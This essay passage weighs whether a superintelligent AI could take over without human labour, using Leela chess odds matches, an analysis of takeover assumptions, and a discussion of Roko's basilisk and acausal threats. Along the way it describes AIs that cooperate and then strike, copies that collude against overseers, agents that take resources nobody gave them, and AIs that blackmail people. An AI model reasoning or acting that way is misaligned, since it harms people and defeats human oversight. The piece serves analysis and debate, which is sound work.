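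The table shows some later results. The first two come from forum posts by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The third is from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and the last is from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

| Leela's missing piece | Opponent | Time for each person | Leela's result |
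|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, a former American champion | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Lost 4.5–3.5 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 strong players in Jerusalem, from club level to international master | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Won 18 games, drew 8, lost 5 |

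In early 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat its chess engine, Leela, over 30 fast games in which Leela started without its queen and the player without a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and only one, Jeffery Xiong, succeeded, with a total score of 20 to 14.

### What each side can learn from the odds games

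People who expect intelligence to win can point out how quickly it has become harder to beat an engine that starts without its queen. titotal easily beat Stockfish this way, but the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a person now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even with its queenless engine in fast games. That is more than a thousand points above titotal's rating, although titotal wasn't playing under the same time pressure. A sceptic who had used the Stockfish games to judge how much extra material a person needs to be safe against an engine would have been badly wrong.

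Sceptics can reply that material still matters a great deal. The players in Jerusalem had an average rating of 2,166, and Leela's results against them matched those of a player rated 2,321. By the Elo formula, an engine rated 3,500 with all its pieces should score more than 0.999 per game against the same players. Playing without a rook therefore lowered Leela's performance by roughly a thousand rating points.

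People also did much better with more time to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at rook odds, people play about 600 rating points better in a long game than in a fast one. This supports the view that people would be safer if an AI needed their labour for years. But Leela spends only a second or two on each move even in long games, whereas a superintelligence could also use the extra years to think, and would probably get far more thinking done than people would.

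An advantage is worth less to someone who can't use it well. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight in chess is worth about a thousand rating points to a player near master level, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who often loses pieces anyway. Similarly, people's control of the power supply would be worth little unless they knew there was a conflict and agreed to act. One of titotal's readers argued that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, so people would have to outwit it just to notice the conflict.

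Leela's record also shows how much practice matters. The ordinary version would almost certainly have beaten Navara with equal pieces, but it lost when it started a knight down, until its developers trained a network to play that way. By December 2025, the versions trained to play with missing pieces had played more than a million games online. A hostile AI might rehearse in simulations, but it couldn't attempt a million real takeovers and learn from the failures.

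The engine also seems to do worst when it has few options. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played only about 15 normal games of chess, beat Leela after several attempts when it played without its bishops and knights. This was partly because the engine eventually had so few moves that the reader could check each one. This suggests that cutting off an AI's accounts, network connections and suppliers might protect people more than having more resources would.

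Leela's online results may make it look better than it is, because people choose which games to play. The same post suggests that people who start winning may lose interest or choose harder odds, while those who keep losing carry on. The organised matches avoid most of this problem, but none of these games can show how an advantage in chess pieces compares with a real-world advantage such as control of a power grid.

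### What each view assumes about the agent

A chess engine's goal is obvious from the rules, but predicting what a hostile AI would do requires several assumptions about what it wants and how it decides.

In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI tries to minimize these assumptions. The AI needs goals only in the sense that it competently steers the world towards particular outcomes. It needn't be conscious, have just one goal or keep the same goals forever. He argues that for most goals, such an AI would kill everyone if it found a "sufficiently cheap and reliable" way. Whether it still needs people affects both conditions. An AI that runs on a power station's electricity would endanger its own supply by killing the staff, and a machine that nobody has tested isn't reliable.

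In Yudkowsky's email scenario, the AI needs little patience because the whole plan takes weeks, but it must be either very sure of its design or willing to gamble on it. AI Impacts' argument requires the AI to care what happens after people die, to understand how much it depends on them, and to dislike the risk of losing them. The view that an AI would win by making itself useful requires the most, because the AI has to keep the same aims for years while its developers retrain and replace it, and its many copies have to stay on the same side.

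Suppose an AI would depend on people for ten more years. If it had long-term goals, wanted to survive, was patient, accepted some risk and could rely on its copies, it would probably cooperate for those ten years and then take over. The table shows how this might change if one of the assumptions were false.

| Assumption dropped | What might happen instead |
|---|---|
| Long-term goals | The AI doesn't prepare a takeover, though it might still cause great harm for a quick result |
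| Self-preservation | It attacks as soon as it can, because losing its power supply doesn't deter it |
| Patience | It attacks too early and probably destroys itself as well |
| Acceptance of risk | It settles for a modest but secure share of the world's resources |
| Cooperation among copies | Some copies warn people or make separate deals with them |

Needing people's labour could deter an AI from killing them even if it were indifferent to its own survival, because it could still care about its goals. An AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with paperclips might be willing to let a successor do the work, but the successor would need electricity too. The need for labour would fail to deter the AI only if it wanted nothing that had to be done after people died.

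Two equally intelligent AIs could treat people very differently if they have different attitudes to risk. Suppose an AI can either stay peaceful and have 1% of all resources for certain, or attack, with a 30% chance of taking everything and a 70% chance of getting nothing. Let having everything be worth 1 to it. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to the AI, attacking is worth 0.30 and peace is worth 0.01, so it attacks. But if the value it gets grows only with the fourth root of its resources, peace is worth about 0.32, so it stays peaceful. The choice between striking now and waiting, worked out earlier for an AI that cares only about its chance of success, also depends on the AI's attitude to risk.

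Cooperation among copies matters most to Karnofsky's argument that AIs could win by numbers. If even one in a million of his 300 million copies reported the plot, people would have 300 informers. However, copies of one model tend to think alike, so their choices might not be independent. Perhaps none would report the plot, or so many would refuse to join that it never started. But the copies would have different experiences at work, which could make them think less alike over time.

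### Whether such a story can be tested

A prediction that leaves out the details is hard to check. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. All three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they write that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They want a theory that also makes predictions about earlier systems, not proof in the form of a hostile superintelligence, so that people can find out whether the theory is wrong before it is too late.

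Most of their essay is about what AIs will want. They think Yudkowsky and Soares are unreasonably suspicious of friendly AIs. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade biscuits to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence. They also argue that the bad behaviour cited in the book's online supplement, such as blackmail and cheating, looks human rather than alien. The later break-out by OpenAI's agents is stronger evidence that AIs will seek resources nobody gave them, though not that they want to be rid of people.

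The objection also applies to the claim that a clever enough AI could do without human help. Yudkowsky's example of Kasparov partly answers it. The prediction that Kasparov will win specifies no moves, but a huge number of final positions would prove it wrong, so a prediction can be testable without details. Predictions about a takeover are harder to test because people can't watch a hundred attempts and count the results, and they might not survive the first.

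Some defenders add that a prediction can be tested only against a rival prediction. If two people both expect superintelligence and disagree only about whether it will kill everyone, neither can prove the other wrong beforehand. This is true of the final outcome, but one of them may still make more testable predictions about what happens before then. A prediction that each new model will be easier to control could be proved wrong next year, whereas nothing AIs do before a takeover could disprove the claim that they may behave well or badly until the day they take over.

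A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected that accepting only experimental evidence unfairly excludes other good arguments. Theory can predict what nobody has tried, as when Tsiolkovsky used well-tested laws of motion to calculate that rockets could reach space. But nobody has comparable laws for how much a given amount of intelligence can achieve with a given amount of human help.

None of this makes it safe to accept the sceptics' conclusion. Alexander mocks the inference from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A claim can be hard to test and still be true. The objection does undermine great confidence in either a quick takeover or decades of dependence on humans, because both are predictions about an agent that nobody has observed.

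Barnett and colleagues expect the uncertainty to shrink as AIs improve. They compare a moderately powerful AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world either. People could observe such AIs, fix what went wrong and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares respond by comparing AIs to enslaved dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, one day they will all be adults and will together kill their owners. The comparison holds only if AIs are patient and act together, and researchers can start to examine whether they have those traits.

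### Claims that people can check sooner

Researchers could ask a model to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, and between a certain gain and a gamble. They could also run many copies in a simulated company and see whether one copy reports another's misconduct. A model that recognised the test might behave differently in real life, so a good result would be only weakly reassuring.

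Tests of ability can get around part of this problem by using people as the attackers. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes one such approach from earlier work on controlling AIs, in which a team of people looks for ways an AI could get past a company's safeguards. The team can learn from failed attempts and try again, while an AI that got caught would face much worse consequences. So if the team can't find a way through, an AI of similar ability probably can't either. The method becomes less useful as AIs become much smarter than the team.

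Games could help show how far intelligence makes up for missing resources. One reader of the Leela data wanted odds versions of StarCraft and Catan, in which the AI starts at a disadvantage. StarCraft hides the opponent's forces and Catan lets players trade, so both would be closer to real conflicts than chess. Yudkowsky's side would gain support if each improvement in the AI let it overcome a much larger handicap, while titotal's would gain support if the handicap it could overcome levelled off.

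To help settle the dispute about one-shot design, researchers could also ask an AI to design a harmless device of a kind nobody has built before, then count how many prototypes it needs. Repeating this with each new generation of models would show whether the number is falling towards one, and how fast.

Companies could also lock the doors of an automated data centre, with its own power supply and a stock of spare parts, and time how long it ran before somebody had to go in and fix something. They would not need to guess the AI's goals, and an AI trying to look harmless could affect the result only by deliberately letting the machines fail.

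## Whether an AI that does not yet exist could recruit helpers by threats

An AI normally has to exist before it can pay, fool or threaten anyone. In July 2010 Roko, a user of the community blog LessWrong, suggested an exception. He argued that people might work for an AI that nobody had built yet because they expected it to punish them later if they didn't.

An AI that does not yet exist would be making an acausal threat if it recruited helpers by the prospect of punishing those who refused. Such a threat involves no contact and works only because the target predicts what the threatener will decide. The idea later became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument would supposedly put someone at risk. Other LessWrong users rejected it at the time, and scepticism has grown since. The AI would gain nothing by punishing people for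 decisions they had already made, and nobody knows enough about a future AI to give it a reason to punish them regardless.

### What Roko argued

Roko was writing about an AI meant to be benevolent. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Roko reasoned that such an AI would want people to have built it as early as possible, so that it could do more good. It might therefore punish anyone who had known about the dangers facing humanity but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more. Roko thought the AI would particularly target those who had considered his argument, because they had the best chance of predicting its behaviour.

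Rob Bensinger points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that Roko offered the argument as a reason never to build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind. Many later accounts instead describe it as an attempt to frighten people into funding AI research. When another user objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to Yudkowsky's institute, not donations, Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted a different design that couldn't use punishment to motivate people who were trying to reduce the risks.

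The mistake is easy to make because Roko's main claim was conditional. If building a certain AI would lead to punishment for those who hadn't helped, one person might decide to help and another might decide to stop the project. According to Bensinger, RationalWiki described the basilisk as an argument that people used to raise money, but nobody ever gave an example of this. News sites then repeated the claim.

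### Cooperating without contact

Roko's argument drew on research into the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect for that reason, they get $1 each instead of $10.

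Causal decision theory, the most popular theory of rational choice among specialists, evaluates an action by what it causes. One player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so under this theory a player should defect, even against an exact copy of themselves. But two copies in the same situation will make the same choice, so they will get either $10 each by cooperating or $1 each by defecting, and cooperating is clearly better.

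Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory partly to deal with such cases. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were deciding the result of a calculation that both players are carrying out, so it cooperates with its copy. Two agents that aren't copies can also cooperate if both follow the theory and each knows that the other does.

The resemblance has to be fairly close. Suppose the other player reasons in a similar way and so makes the same choice with probability p. An agent that takes this into account expects 10p dollars from cooperating and p + 15(1 − p) dollars from defecting, so cooperating is better only if p is above 0.625. Below that, an agent following timeless decision theory would also defect.

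None of this requires the players to communicate, and they could even live at different times. Roko saw that a threat might work the same way.

### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice is alive today and Bob is an AI that somebody will build later. Bob will be programmed to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice has an exact copy of his source code and is certain he will exist. She can work out what he will do, so she has a reason to leave the money even though Bob has never contacted her.

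If Bob followed causal decision theory, the threat would fail. By the time he existed, Alice would have made her decision, and punishing her would use resources without changing it. Alice could see from his code that he wouldn't punish her, so she could keep her money.

If Bob followed timeless decision theory, he might reason differently. Alice predicts his behaviour by running his decision process in her head, so she will have predicted whatever he decides. If he decides to punish her for refusing, she will therefore have foreseen it and complied. On this reasoning, Bob might really carry out the threat if she refused, and Alice would know it.

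The case depends on Alice knowing Bob's code in detail. If she had only a rough idea of it, he could leave out the punishment without her noticing. The case also depends on Alice being willing to give in when she sees a real threat.

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer scientists have studied games in which players have this kind of knowledge. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

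For example, both players in the prisoner's dilemma could submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and get $10 each. If one player switched to another program, the other player's program would defect and the one who switched would get at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. But this kind of cooperation breaks down easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if somebody added an irrelevant comment to one copy's code, the other would defect.

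In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) found a more robust method. Their program FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if and only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. FairBot's code guarantees that two FairBots will cooperate if there is a proof that they will, so by the theorem that proof exists, and both programs find it. This works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages.

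Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, each program can have a small chance of cooperating without simulating the other. If that chance is 5%, the chain lasts 20 runs on average.

None of these programs threatens anyone, but a threat can also be part of a program equilibrium. Suppose Alice's payment costs her 5 and is worth 5 to Bob, while a punishment costs her 20 and costs him 1. If they could read each other's code, both of these pairs would be stable:

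| Alice's program | Bob's program | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only if Bob's code would punish a refusal | Punish a refusal | −5 | 5 |
| Never pay | Never punish | 0 | 0 |

In the first pair, Alice would lose 20 by refusing, and Bob would lose her payment if he removed the punishment from his code. In the second, Alice already has the best result she can get, and Bob would lose 1 if he started punishing her. So perfect knowledge makes the threat possible but not inevitable. Nobody has proved that agents following timeless decision theory would give in to blackmail.

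Barasz and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, warn against applying their results to people. They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial and write that people's abilities to read one another "bear only the slightest analogy" to it.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied programs that know less about each other. They proved that if both players can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other side, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. The same reasoning applies to Bob. If Alice couldn't tell a version of him that punishes from one that doesn't, he could switch to the second without losing any payments. He would also save the resources needed to punish the people who would refuse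 to pay in any case.

In simulations, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they could see more of each other. The researchers mainly worry about AIs colluding against their human overseers. AIs built from the same model, or with access to each other's code, might know enough about one another to cooperate without contact. Such cooperation is much more plausible than an AI threatening people who know almost nothing about it.

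### A threat or a bluff

An AI would like people to believe its threat, but that doesn't mean it would want to carry it out. Suppose a person gives an amount of help H if they predict that the AI will punish a refusal, and a smaller amount L if they predict that it won't. Let q be the chance that their prediction is right, whichever policy the AI really has. If the AI really would punish them, it can expect help of

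qH + (1 − q)L.

If it is bluffing, it can expect

(1 − q)H + qL.

A real threat therefore gains the AI

(2q − 1)(H − L)

more than a bluff. It is worth making only if this is more than the AI expects to spend on punishing people who refuse.

Suppose that believing the threat makes a person work an extra 100 hours. If people always predict correctly whether the AI would carry out its threat, a real threat gets 100 more hours from each person than a bluff. If they are right 75% of the time, it gets 50 more on average, and at 51% it gets only 2 more. At 50%, which is no better than chance, the gain is zero and the AI has no reason to punish anybody.

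People's predictions about an AI that doesn't exist yet are likely to be uninformative. There is no code to read, and the developers may not have chosen a design. Someone who imagines a vengeful AI today would imagine the same one whether or not the real AI turned out to be vengeful. Vingean uncertainty makes accurate prediction even harder, because people can't foresee a smarter agent's particular choices, such as whether to carry out a threat.

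Fear alone would not give the AI a reason to punish anyone. A person who always expects punishment is right only if the threat is real and not a bluff, so their average accuracy across the two cases is 50%. They might work very hard for the future AI, but they would work just as hard if it were bluffing.

The gain is also zero if people refuse no matter what they predict, because H and L are then equal. This holds even if q is 1, so the AI would have no reason to threaten someone who understood it perfectly but would not give in.

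The calculation doesn't rule out a real threat in every case. Punishing people might take almost none of a superintelligence's resources. If it took resources worth one hour of help in the example, the AI would gain from the threat as soon as people were right about its policy more than 50.5% of the time. The case against the threat therefore depends on people knowing essentially nothing about the AI's policy, or refusing to give in, and not on punishment taking a lot of resources.

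The calculation also assumes that the AI would take into account predictions people made before it existed. An AI that followed causal decision theory wouldn't, so it would have no reason to punish anyone, however accurate their predictions had been.

Even a successful threat would probably get the AI little help. An AI that doesn't exist can't tell anyone to rent a server or repair a power station. At most, the threat could make people work harder on AI in general, which companies already pay many people to do. Frightened people wouldn't know which project would lead to the AI they feared, and helping the wrong one might make that AI less likely.

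### How people responded

In 2010 other LessWrong users objected that once the AI existed, it would see punishing people for past decisions as a waste of resources. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in a comment, where he also argued that people could accept acausal deals that benefit both sides and ignore acausal blackmail. He deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for about five years.

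Many outsiders took the ban as a sign that Yudkowsky and his readers believed the argument. In 2014 the magazine Slate described LessWrong users as "freaked out by Roko's Basilisk". Bensinger objects that the article never established how many of them, if any, believed the argument. He blames the ban for much of the confusion, because it kept users from explaining what they thought.

Yudkowsky explained on Reddit in 2014 that he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that somebody might find a version of the argument that worked, and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. He admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish. Bensinger agrees that Yudkowsky handled it badly. A loud public scolding was the wrong response if the idea might have been dangerous, and the ban served little purpose if it wasn't.

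In the same discussion, Yudkowsky explained why he thought the threat would fail. Under causal decision theory, the AI has no reason to follow through. Other decision theories might give it one, but only if the target knew a great deal about the AI, because the AI would much rather have people believe the threat without punishing them. He said that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target for such blackmail, even on purpose. The coin-toss case in the calculation illustrates the same point. He added that he knew of further obstacles but wouldn't describe them, in case somebody found a way around them. Those carry little weight because nobody can examine them, but the arguments he did give hold up without them.

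Yudkowsky has since illustrated the policy of refusing with a different game. Suppose he and another player have to agree on how to divide $10. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing if he refuses. He would agree with a probability slightly below five in six, so the other player would get slightly less than $5 on average and gain nothing by demanding more. If the other player had no fair claim to any of the money, the same rule would mean never paying.

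### Arguments that it might still work

A few people still think such threats might work on humans. They usually drop Roko's assumption that the AI is benevolent, which avoids the objection that a benevolent AI wouldn't torture anyone. They imagine a misaligned AI that can achieve its goal only if somebody builds it, and so has a reason to want people's help.

They argue that a person wouldn't need a detailed model of the whole AI, because most of what goes on in a superintelligence has nothing to do with whether it punishes people, and the reasoning behind the threat is simple enough for a human to follow. But a person who follows the reasoning still can't tell whether the AI will act on it. In the table, even Alice and Bob could reach a stable result with or without punishment. The AI could also go through the same reasoning as the person, conclude that it had already received all the help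 it would get, and punish no one.

People who understand the threat can still refuse to give in to it. In the calculation, the AI gains nothing by threatening people who never give in, however well they understand the threat, and someone can adopt that policy after hearing the argument. Some of those who take the threat seriously worry that it is too late for them to ignore it because they already understand it. Yudkowsky's 2010 comment may have encouraged this worry, since he told people not to think about blackmailers in too much detail.

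The idea of the threat already frightens some people, and it may well have led a few to change their plans. This might suggest that the threat would bring in help, but those people acted without knowing anything about the real AI's policy, so the AI would gain nothing by punishing others like them.

Critics also point out that many different AIs might come to exist and make opposite demands. One might punish people who didn't help to build it, while a rival might punish those who did. If helping the first AI lowered someone's chance of being punished by that AI by one in a million, but raised their chance of being punished by its rivals by two in a million, they would be safer doing nothing. Nobody knows either number, or even which is larger.

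Those who think the threat could work reply that the original version is simpler and better known than its rivals, and that the AIs might agree to threaten people together. But how well known an idea is has little to do with which AI people end up building. The AIs would also have trouble sharing the benefits of a joint threat, because making one of them more likely to exist makes others less likely.

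The same people disagree about whether superintelligences would avoid blackmail on principle. Optimists think nearly every agent would be better off if nobody made such threats, so advanced AIs might all follow a rule against making them. Pessimists answer that the rule might protect only other AIs, much as people leave animals out of their agreements. Neither side has much evidence, but the case against Roko's argument doesn't depend on AIs having such a rule.

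*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a forum post, presents a version of the threat in which the target might already be inside a simulation. Its author supposes that only one person in 10,000 would ever wonder about this question in an ordinary world, but that nearly everyone would in a universe that AIs had filled with simulated people pondering it. Wondering about it would then raise the odds of being in the simulated universe by a factor of 10,000.

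That increase has to be weighed against how unlikely such a universe was to begin with. Someone who started at a billion to one against it would still be at 100,000 to one against. The post also concedes that the same reasoning would favour any theory, however absurd, in which most observers have exactly the reader's thoughts. In the replies, one commenter compares the argument to Pascal's wager, the claim that people should believe in God in case he punishes unbelievers. It is just as easy to imagine gods, or AIs, that punish people for the opposite choice.

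The last argument for giving in is that the punishment could be so terrible that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. This reasoning leaves out how likely the punishment is. It also gives no guidance, since people can imagine equally terrible punishments for giving in.

Promises might influence people more than threats. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* doubted that Roko's argument had changed how anybody invests in AI. But the commenter had met two people who hoped a future AI would reward them for making it more likely to exist, an idea neither had got from Roko.

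An AI that already existed could also use Roko's argument to frighten somebody into helping it, but this would be an ordinary threat, and the target could report it. One reader of Bensinger's post recalls that something similar worked at least once in a role-playing experiment in which a person played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement.
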